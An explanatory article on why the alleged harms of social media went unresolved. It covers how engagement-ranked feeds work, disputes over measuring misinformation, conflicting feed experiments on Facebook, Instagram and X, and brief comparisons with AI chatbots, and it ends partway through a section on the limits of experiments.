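# Why the harms of social media went unresolved, and what that predicts for AI chatbots

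## What were the harms, and in what sense did they go unresolved?

Social media platforms are services, such as Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter), where users post and a company ranks what others see. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of users at nearly five billion. For more than a decade, researchers, journalists and some of the companies' own staff have warned that platforms spread misinformation (false or misleading content, whether or not the sender means to deceive) and that the software that picks and ranks posts harms some of the people who see them. Most of what they warned about was still in place in 2026.

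Meanwhile, AI chatbots have come into wide use in about four years, and some people who worked on or studied social media now expect its problems to be repeated. Whether they are right depends on why those problems lasted, so this section first describes what they were.

### How a feed works

A feed is the scrolling list that a user sees on opening the app. Software called a recommender system builds it, and the method has barely changed in outline. Mosseri (2018), in *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat*, described four elements of Facebook's version: the available posts, signals about them, predictions of how the user will react, and a score for each post. *Facebook Feed AI system*, which Facebook's parent company Meta updated in June 2026, describes the same four.

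The system first gathers candidate posts, which on Facebook are mainly new posts from friends, groups and followed pages, minus any that moderators or software have flagged for breaking the rules. A lightweight model narrows these to about 500. Other models then estimate how likely the user is to react to each post in various ways, such as commenting, sharing or watching to a certain point. Facebook has over 100 of these prediction models, according to Meta's *Ranking and content*. The system combines the estimates into a score and sorts the posts by it, with some adjustment to keep a single group or page from filling the screen. Finally, it adds advertisements and suggested posts from strangers.

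At its core the score is a weighted sum. The platform multiplies each predicted probability *p* by a weight *w* that its engineers have set, and adds the results:

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + …

In 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish its ranking formula. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* explains the formula as a weighted combination of predicted reactions. The notes to xAI's *X algorithm*, the code that X released in 2026, still describe this kind of formula.

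An example with invented numbers shows how the weights affect ranking. Suppose a like counts 1, a comment 10 and a share 20, and the system has two posts to order for one user. The first is a cousin's holiday photo. The models predict a 0.30 chance of a like, 0.02 of a comment and 0.005 of a share, so the photo scores 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.60. The second is an angry post alleging fraud in a local election, with chances of 0.08, 0.05 and 0.03. It scores 0.08 + 0.50 + 0.60 = 1.18 and ranks first, although the user is almost four times as likely to like the photo. If the engineers cut the weights on comments and shares to 2 each and change nothing else, the photo scores 0.35 and the allegation 0.24, so the photo ranks first.

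Under the original weights, the user sees the allegation first and comments on it. The system records the comment and, the next time a similar post comes up, puts the chance of a comment at 0.07 instead of 0.05. That post scores 1.38. The ranking has influenced the behaviour it learns from, and this loop runs all day for every user.

Real weights have been at least as lopsided. Facebook's 2018 formula counted a reshare 30 times as heavily as a like, and in 2020 the company cut the reshare weight to 1.5. Those figures come from leaked documents that the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan analysed in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). Real probabilities are much lower than the ones above, since users on most platforms engage with fewer than one in a hundred recommended posts. The software's predictions are poor for any one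 person but fairly accurate across large numbers of people.

The toy score has no term for whether the election was actually rigged. Facebook handles accuracy separately, by using a "false" rating from a fact-checking partner as one of its signals and ranking problematic posts lower.

Engagement-based ranking orders items by the predicted chance that a user will click, react, comment, share or keep watching, and there are decent practical reasons for it. A company may care about loyal users, advertising revenue or even the health of public debate, but it has no good way to tell how showing one post at one moment affects any of these, whereas clicks and comments arrive immediately for every post. Some kind of ranking is also hard to avoid. Instagram reported that in 2016, before it ranked its feed, users missed 70% of the posts in it. Ranking also finds audiences for niche material that would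 never support its own channel, such as restaurant tips for a small town.

### A short chronology

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan traces how ranking spread from platform to platform. After about 2020, the main events are mostly leaks, lawsuits and statutes.

- **2004.** Facebook launches.
- **2010.** Facebook orders its feed with EdgeRank, a hand-written formula based on the user's closeness to the poster, the type of item and its age. Machine learning later replaces it.
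- **2012.** YouTube stops ranking videos by expected clicks, which had filled the site with clickbait thumbnails, and turns to expected watch time. Facebook buys Instagram.
- **2016.** Twitter introduces a ranked feed. The Chinese company ByteDance launches TikTok, with ranking as the core of the product.
- **2018.** Facebook adopts "meaningful social interactions", the weighted formula with the heavy reshare weight.
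- **2021.** Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaks internal documents.
- **2022.** OpenAI launches ChatGPT.
- **2023.** A group of US states sues Meta over features that, they allege, it built to keep children on its apps, according to TechSpot's *Meta agrees to pay up to $18 billion to end trial*.
- **2024.** Instagram introduces restricted accounts for teenagers.
- **2025.** Australia becomes the first country to ban under-16s from social media, in December.
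- **2026.** A verdict and a settlement follow in American cases over teenagers' use of social media, and OpenAI introduces teen accounts for ChatGPT.

### Three kinds of alleged harm

People who say that social media is harmful are often talking about quite different things.

One complaint is that platforms spread false claims about vaccines or elections to people who would not otherwise see them. Such a claim can do harm only if someone sees it, believes it, and acts differently as a result.

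Another concern is how ranking affects politics and public debate, even when the content is true. If angry posts draw more comments, a system that favours posts with more comments will show more angry ones, and politicians and publishers will learn to produce them. Critics blame this process for polarisation, meaning growing hostility between political camps. The alleged damage extends to people who have never used the app, since they live under the same governments as those who have.

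The complaint about the young is closer to a product-safety claim. It is that platforms lead some children and teenagers to use them compulsively, or leave them distressed, through push notifications and endless feeds as well as ranking. In November 2026 the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* described a loop that matches the one above, in which the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of that type the feed recommends. The Commission is worried about repeated exposure to videos about sadness, isolation or body image, which could harm a teenager even if the videos contain no false statements.

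### Three senses of "unresolved"

A harm can go unresolved in at least three ways, and they need not coincide.

- **Researchers did not agree.** Specialists never settled on the direction and rough size of the effect.
- **Products did not change.** The company left the disputed design as the default for the users concerned. An optional setting that few people find does not count as a change.
- **No binding rule applied.** No statute in force, final decision or enforceable settlement dealt with the harm. Bills, complaints and preliminary findings do not count.

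None of these shows how bad the harm was. Researchers may fail to agree because an effect is small, and a company may leave a design alone because most of its users like it.

By late 2026 the position was roughly as follows.

| Alleged harm | Did researchers agree? | Did products change? | Did a binding rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False content | No | Yes, but Meta may now drop its fact-checkers | Partly: a general EU duty to manage risks, no comparable US rule |
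| Effects of ranking on politics and debate | No, and the estimates are least clear here | Little: ranking is still the default | Partly, as above |
| Compulsive use or distress among the young | No | Yes, mostly since 2024 | Increasingly: an Australian age limit and a US settlement with Meta |

The first column is the easiest to fill in. Bak-Coleman and colleagues judge that the research is compelling enough to raise concern but has not produced consensus, and that the estimates are least certain for polarisation, extremism and voting. They take a side in this dispute, arguing that the well-known experiments on feeds probably understate the effects. But researchers who find those experiments reassuring would hardly claim that the argument is over.

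Social media products have changed how they handle false content, and may be about to change back. Meta has paid professional fact-checkers for years. In September 2026 it was testing a possible replacement in 16 Latin American countries, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). Under Community Notes, users write the corrections. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, asked it to keep both. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that notes on Instagram covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. One website's list is a narrow sample, but the true share could be several times higher and still be low.

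Ranking has changed the least of the disputed designs. Facebook users can switch to a newest-first view, and X publishes ranking code, but on both services the engagement score still determines what most people see first.

The rules on young users have changed the most. Kovac, in *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes*, reports that Meta's settlement with the states, filed in August 2026, sets a default limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram for under-18s. The European Commission issued preliminary findings of addictive design against TikTok in February and against Instagram and Facebook in July. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reported that TikTok's parent company could be fined up to 6% of its global turnover, and that TikTok called the findings "categorically false". Neither company has to redesign anything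 until the Commission reaches a final decision.

Even a rule in force may not change much. Meta removed about 1.5 million accounts in the first year of Australia's social media ban for under-16s (The Straits Times, *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*, 2026). But when a University of Newcastle team surveyed 408 adolescents before the ban and three months into it, more than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms, some through fake accounts or a friend's login (Xinhua, *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact*, 2026). The sample is small and three months is early, but the survey comes closer than the number of removed accounts to measuring whether the law achieved its purpose.

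### Four candidate causes

Why did so much stay open for so long? Four explanations recur.

The harms of social media are hard to measure because almost everyone uses it or lives among people who do, so researchers cannot find a comparable population without it. Experiments that change some users' feeds are also hard to interpret, because users with changed and unchanged feeds affect one another.

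Social media companies hold the data, and outsiders have mostly seen what the companies chose to share. As of 2023, Narayanan knew of only two published studies in which a major platform examined the effects of its own algorithms.

Engaged users come back and see more advertisements, so a change that makes the feed healthier but users less engaged costs the company money.

Napoli and Adi, in *On moving fast and breaking things . . . again*, fault governments for treating innovation as the guiding principle, relying on self-regulation and never creating a dedicated regulator. American lawmakers face a further obstacle, because many attempts to regulate how platforms rank content raise serious free-speech concerns under the First Amendment, according to the R Street Institute's *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms*.

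These causes reinforce one another, because researchers cannot measure harms without data, and legislators have less to act on without measurements. But the table suggests that a lack of measurement is probably not the full explanation. Australia legislated, and Meta settled while denying all wrongdoing, when the science on young people was still in dispute. So action did not require researchers to agree, at least where children were concerned.

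### How a chatbot differs from a feed

A feed selects from what other people have posted. A chatbot writes its own answer, in private, for one person.

This affects each of the four causes, though not always in the same direction. A chatbot has no viral posts to promote, so one user's conversation has less direct effect on what another user sees, which should make some experiments simpler. But outside scrutiny gets harder. Belli (2026), who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, points out in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that researchers can at least collect what a feed shows to public profiles, whereas only the user and the company see a chatbot conversation, so an auditor has to ask users to donate their chats. The company also learns more about each person, because a chatbot user may simply say what a social media platform has to infer from clicks,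 such as that they own a dog or are depressed.

The distinction between social media and chatbots is already blurring. Some social media apps contain chatbots, and X ranks posts with a model derived from Grok, the language model behind a chatbot. But children use the two very differently. Many go to a chatbot for help with homework, and some have formed unhealthy attachments to one, according to *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. OpenAI introduced teen accounts about four years after launching ChatGPT, while Meta introduced them on Instagram twelve years after buying it. ChatGPT's teen accounts ban romantic chats and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings for the user, restrictions that don't apply to a feed of other people's videos. Experts told the Associated Press that the protections in Meta's settlement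 would not carry over easily to chatbots. For example, a rule that hides the number of likes on a post would have no use in a private conversation.

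## Why could researchers not agree on how much harm misinformation did?

Researchers disagreed about how much harm misinformation did, even though it might seem the easiest of the alleged harms to measure because fact-checkers can look up whether a claim is true. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the research and concluded that most people see very little false content. On the same day, the same journal, *Nature*, ran a comment arguing that misinformation threatens democracy more than people think. David Rothschild, an economist at Microsoft Research who co-wrote the review, suggested in Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* that the two groups were talking past each other.

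To estimate the harm misinformation does, researchers have to decide what counts as misinformation, then find out how many people see it and what effect seeing it has. They gave very different figures for how many people see it, mostly because they defined it differently. They also disagree about its effects, and better definitions would not settle that disagreement.

### What counts as misinformation?

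In January 2021 the *Chicago Tribune* published a story whose headline began "A 'healthy' doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID-19 vaccine". The doctor had indeed died, and the article made clear that authorities had not established a link to the vaccine. But most people who saw the story on Facebook probably read only the headline.

According to the Pulitzer Center's *A Field's Dilemmas* (2024), the American Psychological Association treats this story as a prime example of misinformation. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist who also co-wrote the *Nature* review, doesn't think the label is useful here. *A survey of expert views on misinformation* (2023), by Sacha Altay and colleagues, found that 150 specialists agreed that misinformation means false and misleading information, but disagreed about what that includes. Just over half were at least inclined to count clickbait headlines.

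Kate Starbird, who studies election rumours at the University of Washington, objects to counting individual items at all. Disinformation campaigns often work by amplifying selected news stories, most or all of which may be true. A fact-checker could therefore find every story accurate and miss the campaign.

### One set of data, several answers

Data on a single topic show how much the definition of misinformation matters. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand studied 13,206 links about vaccines that reached wide audiences on Facebook during the first three months of the American vaccine rollout. The links drew 2.7 billion views, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). The table shows the share of those views that a researcher would report as misinformation under each of four definitions.

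| What the researcher counts | Views | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stories that fact-checkers flagged as false | about 8 million | 0.3% |
| Flagged stories, plus the *Tribune* story | about 63 million | 2.3% |
| Everything from outlets rated as low in credibility | about 138 million | 5.1% |
| Low-credibility outlets, plus the *Tribune* story | about 193 million | 7.1% |

The last figure is more than twenty times the first, and the *Tribune*'s story is the only misleading one added from a reputable outlet. Adding every similar headline would raise the share further.

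Each method has a known bias. Rating whole outlets lets a researcher apply one list of websites to millions of links, but it counts true stories from unreliable outlets as misinformation and misses bad stories in respectable papers. Checking individual stories is more precise, but fact-checkers have time for only a small part of what circulates, so the measured share of misinformation is too low. Including misleading stories captures the *Tribune* headline, but it requires a judgement that many readers will dispute.

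Rogers (2020), in *The scale of Facebook's problem depends upon how 'fake news' is classified*, found a similar gap when he compared reactions, comments and shares on fake and mainstream election stories in early 2020. The ratio of fake to mainstream was 1 to 3.5 when he counted hyperpartisan sites as fake news, and 1 to 9 when he counted only conspiracy sites and sites that imitate real newspapers.

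The share also depends on what the researcher divides by. The 2.7 billion views cover only links about vaccines. If such links made up 1% of everything people saw on Facebook (an invented figure), the 5.1% from low-credibility outlets would be about 0.05% of the feed. Before the 2016 US election, posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook, a number the press repeated widely. Budak and colleagues point out that the same posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds.

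The newest measurement is less of an outlier than it looks, because it covers only posts about contested public questions. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) found that misinformation made up about 25% of the posts people saw in TikTok samples from France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain in October 2025. The figure rises to about 43% if it includes abusive posts and "borderline" ones, which feed a misleading narrative without stating anything false. The researchers searched for posts on five contested topics, such as migration and the war in Ukraine, and half of their keywords were ambiguous or typical of misleading claims ("climate scam", for example). They then removed entertainment and sport, so the 25% is a poor guide to how much of what people see on TikTok overall is false.

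*Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the project's first round of data and found that the choice of keywords could widen the margin of error beyond what ordinary sampling produces. Still, Instagram's rate was about 8% on the same topics, so TikTok probably does carry more misinformation than some of its rivals.

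### The case that exposure is low

Most of the studies that Budak and colleagues reviewed rate whole outlets and compare them with everything else people read or watch. Measured this way, misinformation is a small share of what people consume, and a few people consume most of it.

- Untrustworthy websites received 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites around the 2016 election.
- Fake news sites made up 0.1% of the American media diet once researchers included television.
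- On Twitter, 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious sites during and just after the 2016 campaign.
- On YouTube, 6.3% of users accounted for 79.8% of exposure to extremist channels in the second half of 2020.

Americans estimate that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation. Budak and colleagues blame such beliefs partly on reports that give a large number of views without total views for comparison, and on reports that use shares and comments to stand in for what people see. In one study, fake news sites received 7.0% of the clicks on links that users had shared publicly at least 100 times, but 2.5% of clicks in representative data.

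They also argue that recommendation algorithms are not the main reason people see false and extreme content. Only 0.4% of YouTube's recommendations led to extremist channels, while 41% of views of far-right videos came from links outside YouTube. Researchers also trained automated accounts on real people's viewing histories, then let them follow the recommendations. The accounts ended up with less partisan videos than the people had chosen. When the far-right network Parler went offline in 2021, its users got their fringe content from similar sites instead.

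These findings count against the claim that the software leads viewers step by step to extremism when they weren't seeking it. They are weaker evidence about the role of ranking in general. Ranking affects what people click, and clicks affect ranking, so researchers struggle to separate what users want from what platforms show them, as Budak and colleagues admit. An experiment around the 2020 election, in which some Facebook users got an unranked feed, supports their view, but other researchers dispute what it shows.

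The evidence is also fairly old and largely American. Most of the figures date from 2016 to 2021, and the underlying studies usually lack data on what people saw inside mobile apps. Rothschild acknowledged that using TikTok and other short-video services is very different from using the older feeds. The review predicts more false content outside the United States and Western Europe, because platforms put less effort into finding it there. In 2020, Facebook put 3.2 million hours of work into combating misleading content, but only 13% of those hours went to content from outside the United States.

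### Symptom or cause?

In *Why misinformation must not be ignored*, Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2025) disputed the claims that misinformation is too rare to matter and that it has no causal influence on important political or behavioural outcomes. They argued that it is not rare under a reasonably inclusive definition, and that it does change important beliefs and behaviour.

Some of the same researchers had already made the causal argument. In *Thinking Clearly About Misinformation*, Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues asked readers to imagine a world identical to this one but without misinformation. If misinformation were only a symptom of deeper problems, nothing else in that world would change, which they find implausible. Few parents would have suspected the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine of causing autism without the fraudulent research and the press coverage it received. Mistrust of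 science also helped that claim spread, but misinformation can still be a cause, just as a lit match is usually blamed for a house fire that also needed oxygen.

Altay and Mercier (2026) agree in *Misinformation is a symptom* that misinformation should not be ignored and that it shapes the form false beliefs take, such as the belief that vaccines cause autism. But they deny that it therefore causes people to refuse vaccines. They argue that polarisation and mistrust lead people both to accept the false claim and to refuse vaccines. On this account, a mistrustful parent who had never heard the claim about autism would probably have found another reason to refuse.

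The thought experiment shows that removing misinformation would change something, but it does not refute Altay and Mercier's position, because they are asking whether vaccination rates would change, and by how much. Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026) gave a better answer in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause*, arguing that influence runs in both directions. A false claim about one vaccine may deepen a person's mistrust of doctors, which then makes the next claim easier to believe. An experiment in which people see one headline and answer questions a few minutes later would not detect this.

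### Where the two sides conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement over how much misinformation people saw came from differing definitions. Fabricated stories from disreputable websites can be a tiny part of what the average person reads and watches even when misleading content of all kinds is common. The remaining disagreement is partly about what to call "misinformation". The choice matters because people are more willing to ask a company to remove "misinformation" than to ask it to remove a true story with a misleading headline.

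The two sides also agree that a low average effect can hide serious harm. Millions of people came across the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory, which held that Democrats were keeping children prisoner in a Washington pizza restaurant. One of them took a rifle to the restaurant and fired it. Stephan Lewandowsky, a co-author of the reply by Ecker and colleagues, cites the case as proof that false beliefs can lead to action. Nyhan draws the compatible conclusion that the danger lies with a few heavy consumers, whom studies of average effects will miss.

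Researchers disagree about how much misinformation changes behaviour, and there is little direct evidence to settle the question. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a review of 759 misinformation studies found that fewer than 1% looked at what participants later did. Researchers cannot ethically expose people to dangerous falsehoods to see whether they act on them. The American Psychological Association's *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* describes the effects on beliefs as typically very large and those on attitudes as considerably smaller. The political scientist Thomas Wood says that the corrections he tested in several experiments changed people's false beliefs but not how they voted or whether they got vaccinated. This is roughly what Altay and Mercier would predict.

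Some evidence, however, suggests that misinformation can change behaviour. *The gateway (mis)belief model* cites an experiment in which climate misinformation made people less likely to sign a petition against global warming. Signing a petition takes little effort, though. A stronger study relied on the positions of cable channels, which affect what people watch and vary more or less randomly between American towns. It found that exposure to unreliable news sources reduced social distancing early in the COVID-19 pandemic. This is good evidence that misleading information can change behaviour, but it comes from television rather than social media. Misinformation probably changes beliefs easily and behaviour sometimes, though there seems to be no reliable estimate of how often.

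### Vaccine stories on Facebook

Allen, Watts and Rand, in the study that supplied the 2.7 billion views, came closest to measuring exposure and effect together. They treated harm as a product:

impact = persuasive effect of one view × number of views

*Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, 2025) summarises randomised experiments, with 18,725 participants in total, that estimated the persuasive effect of vaccine headlines. Participants saw headlines from 130 stories, some true and some false, and said whether they intended to get vaccinated. A separate group rated the headlines on qualities such as plausibility and political slant. The only quality that reliably predicted a headline's effect on intentions was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was bad for a person's health.

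The researchers then used ratings from ordinary people and a language-processing model to predict the effect of each of the 13,206 links, and multiplied each prediction by the number of Facebook users who had seen that link.

Few people saw the Facebook stories that fact-checkers had flagged, though these did more damage per view than unflagged stories that cast doubt on the COVID vaccine. According to CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, flagged stories lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points across Facebook's roughly 233 million American users, while the unflagged stories lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

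The *Tribune* story shows how this can happen. It had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged stories combined, so the flagged stories would have needed to be more than six times as persuasive per view to do as much harm. Fact-checkers look for the most blatant falsehoods, which tend to come from sources with small audiences. A respectable newspaper like the *Tribune* reaches many more people, and its article contained nothing a fact-checker could mark as false.

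Facebook limited the spread of stories once fact-checkers had flagged them, which is partly why so few people saw them. Without flagging, the ratio might have been much lower than 46, so it doesn't follow that fact-checking was a waste of effort.

The estimate of total harm is less certain than the comparison. Allen and colleagues calculated that as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the sceptical stories. But they measured intentions in a survey and used other research to estimate the effect on actual vaccinations. MIT Sloan describes the analysis as exploratory.

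The vaccine study partly supports both sides. Outright fake news was rare, as Budak and colleagues had found, but misleading content in the wider sense was common and seems to have mattered, as Ecker and colleagues maintain. These findings are compatible, and Watts co-wrote both the vaccine study and the *Nature* review.

### What the dispute did to policy

These researchers would have given a legislator different advice. Budak and colleagues want to hold platforms accountable for the small groups that consume the most false and extreme content, and for the tools that let publishers profit from those groups. In Scientific American's *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away ‘Fake News’*, Allen and Rand would focus on politicians and mainstream headlines, and have platforms rank posts by quality instead of engagement. If Altay and Mercier are right, the main task is to reduce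 mistrust and polarisation, which no rule for Facebook could do alone.

Anyone who opposed a particular rule could also find sound research to quote. A company could cite the finding that fake news was 0.1% of the media diet, and its critics could cite the 46-fold or 3 million figures. Each could make its case without misreporting a study, by leaving out how the study defined misinformation.

Some commentators then made agreement a condition for acting. R Street Institute's *It's Time to Define Misinformation and Disinformation* called for academics, policymakers, the media and the general public to reach a broad consensus on definitions before legislators devised solutions. Cato Institute's *Misleading panic over misinformation* cited the variety of academic definitions in its case against the alarm as a whole. Caution is reasonable, since a law against misinformation without a clear definition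 would let officials decide what is true. Pasquetto, Lim and Bradshaw (2024), in *Misinformed about misinformation*, note that some governments have used such laws against journalists. But Allen and Rand expect that there will almost never be universal agreement about what is misinformation, so a legislator who waits for a broad consensus may wait indefinitely.

Pasquetto and colleagues say researchers are under intense pressure to prove definitively what effects misinformation has in general, and that governments and platforms may have an interest in keeping things as they are. They think the demand for such proof is a mistake. Several American states passed or proposed protections for teenagers against recommendation algorithms without first establishing whether social media is bad for democracy. A narrower question, such as how one design affects one group, is easier to answer.

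It is hard to say how much the dispute delayed regulation. American free-speech law would have been an obstacle to many rules even if every researcher had agreed. The European Union regulated without waiting for researchers to agree. Since July 2025, its Code of Conduct on Disinformation has been a benchmark for whether large platforms comply with the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. The argument over definitions now arises in enforcement. For example, a regulator who wants to know whether TikTok has reduced its risks must first decide whether to use Science Feedback's 25% figure or its 43% figure as the baseline.

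## Why did experiments on social media feeds give conflicting results?

Budak and colleagues doubt the influence of ranking partly because of one very large experiment. In late 2020, researchers switched thousands of Facebook and Instagram users to a feed without engagement-based ranking, and the users' political attitudes did not detectably change. Since then, experiments on X have found that changing the feed shifts some attitudes.

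These results conflict less than they seem to. The researchers changed different things and studied people with different histories on the platforms. Some effects appeared in opinions about policy, and others in dislike of the opposing party. But even together, the experiments can't establish how much a decade of ranked feeds changed politics, which is what most of the argument is about.

All of the experiments randomly assigned people to conditions so that researchers could attribute later differences to the condition. Random assignment normally solves an old problem in media research, which is that heavy users differ from light users in many ways besides how much media they use.

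### Switching the ranking off

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that gave some consenting users a feed with the newest posts first and left the others on the default ranking. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part from late September to late December 2020.

People with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms, and what they saw there changed a lot. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they also saw less abuse and more posts from moderate friends. Yet surveys found no significant change in their positions on issues, political knowledge or affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other.

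A companion experiment removed reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds for three months. Their political attitudes again did not change, but they ended up knowing less about the news, because more of the reshared content came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

Meta took part in this research on terms that gave the academics a good deal of independence. According to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), the company could reject a proposed study only on legal, privacy or feasibility grounds, and the academic lead authors had the final say over what they wrote. However, Meta changed the product while the experiment was running.

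### The emergency changes

Around the election, Facebook made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its feed to make unreliable news less visible. The experiment compared the chronological feed with Facebook's ranked feed, so these changes altered one side of the comparison partway through.

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) used a separate Meta dataset to estimate how much this mattered. Between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets fell by around 24%. The experiment ran for thirteen weeks and ended on 23 December, so this period covered about its last seven weeks.

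Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures caused the whole 24% fall, applied throughout the experiment, and did not affect the chronological feed, then without them the ranked feed's share would have been only about 22% lower than the chronological feed's (0.591 ÷ 0.76 = 0.78). This estimate is rough because the two teams identified untrustworthy content in different ways. It suggests that the emergency measures could explain a large part of the ranked feed's advantage, but probably not all of it.

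The original researchers replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the ranking Facebook was using at the time, and that readers shouldn't extend the result to other periods. They stood by their conclusions and noted that the paper had acknowledged a different ranking system might give different results. In Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, Michael Wagner, the project's independent rapporteur, said that Facebook had publicly announced the changes but that the team had not discussed them much. Meta said it had been forthcoming. Critics of the collaboration complain in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the changes.

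The comparison was valid for the feed Facebook was running at the time, but many readers applied it to the ordinary feed. The dispute is mainly about what people saw, but it also affects the findings on attitudes. Users who kept the ranked feed got an unusually mild version of it, so the experiment may have understated the normal version's effect on attitudes. Researchers can't check this by repeating the experiment under the conditions of the 2020 election.

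### Experiments without the company's help

Researchers have usually needed a platform's cooperation to test its feed. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, later published in *Science*), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues avoided this by recruiting 1,256 X users who agreed to install a browser extension. When a participant opened X, the extension intercepted the feed and sent it to a server, where a language model scored each political post for eight signs of hostility to democracy or to the other party. The extension then moved hostile posts, defined as those with at least four signs, up or down before the participant saw them.

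The experiment lasted ten days, with the feed unchanged for the first three. Participants who then saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than a control group, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers estimated that Americans' feelings towards the other party had taken about three years to cool by that much. Participants' anger and sadness also changed while they were scrolling, but not in the survey after the experiment, so those effects were probably brief.

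Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist commenting in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, thinks the study helps explain the earlier results. He thinks changing which political side people hear from often has little effect, while changing how much animosity they see has a measurable one. He also warned against generalising from the study, because it took place during a heated election campaign and its users' feeds were already full of politics.

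*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested X's own algorithm instead of a modified one. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. The researchers paid people to use one feed or the other, chosen at random, for seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey. About three-quarters of the participants had already been using the ranked feed and the rest the chronological one, so the experiment switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

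Switching on the ranked feed moved an index of opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. For example, 25% of those who switched to the ranked feed thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological one.

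Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The switch-off group was about three times as large as the switch-on group, so a lack of participants doesn't explain the difference. Neither change affected which party people identified with or their affective polarisation.

The accounts people followed may explain the conflicting results. The ranked feed showed more posts from conservative activists, and people new to it began to follow some of those activists. People who left the ranked feed kept following the same accounts, so their chronological feeds still showed posts from mostly the same people. After seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people who had tried the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had never switched.

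Another possible explanation is that the people who started on the chronological feed reacted differently to the algorithm because they had chosen that feed. The difference remained after Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on age, education and similar characteristics, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the longest of these experiments, also used a browser extension. It tested five alternative rankings on the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people for up to six months around the 2024 election. Most of these rankings favoured constructive posts or posts likely to appeal to both parties, and one added news from credible sources. Together, they reduced affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations but had no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence.

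| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram | Ranking switched off | 3 months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | Ranking switched off | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | Ranking switched on | 7 weeks | Policy and news opinions moved 0.12 standard deviations; polarisation did not move |
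| Piccardi and colleagues, X | Hostile posts moved up or down | 7 days | Warmth towards the other party changed by about 2 degrees |
| Stray and colleagues, three platforms | Constructive posts or news favoured | Up to 6 months | Polarisation fell by 0.03 standard deviations |

Experiments that made the same change to the feed got the same result. Switching off the ranking had no detectable effect on any of the three platforms. Affective polarisation changed only when researchers directly targeted the tone or quality of posts. The differences in results are unlikely to reflect a split between rival groups of researchers, because Andrew Guess, who led the 2020 study, and Ceren Budak are both among Stray's co-authors.

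### Four obstacles

Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that experiments on individual users have four problems when they are used to answer questions about society. They expect all four to usually make effects look smaller than they are.

**Hysteresis** is an effect that remains after its cause has gone. If long-time users of the language app Duolingo stopped using it for a week, they would still speak their new language, but this would not show that the app had taught them nothing.

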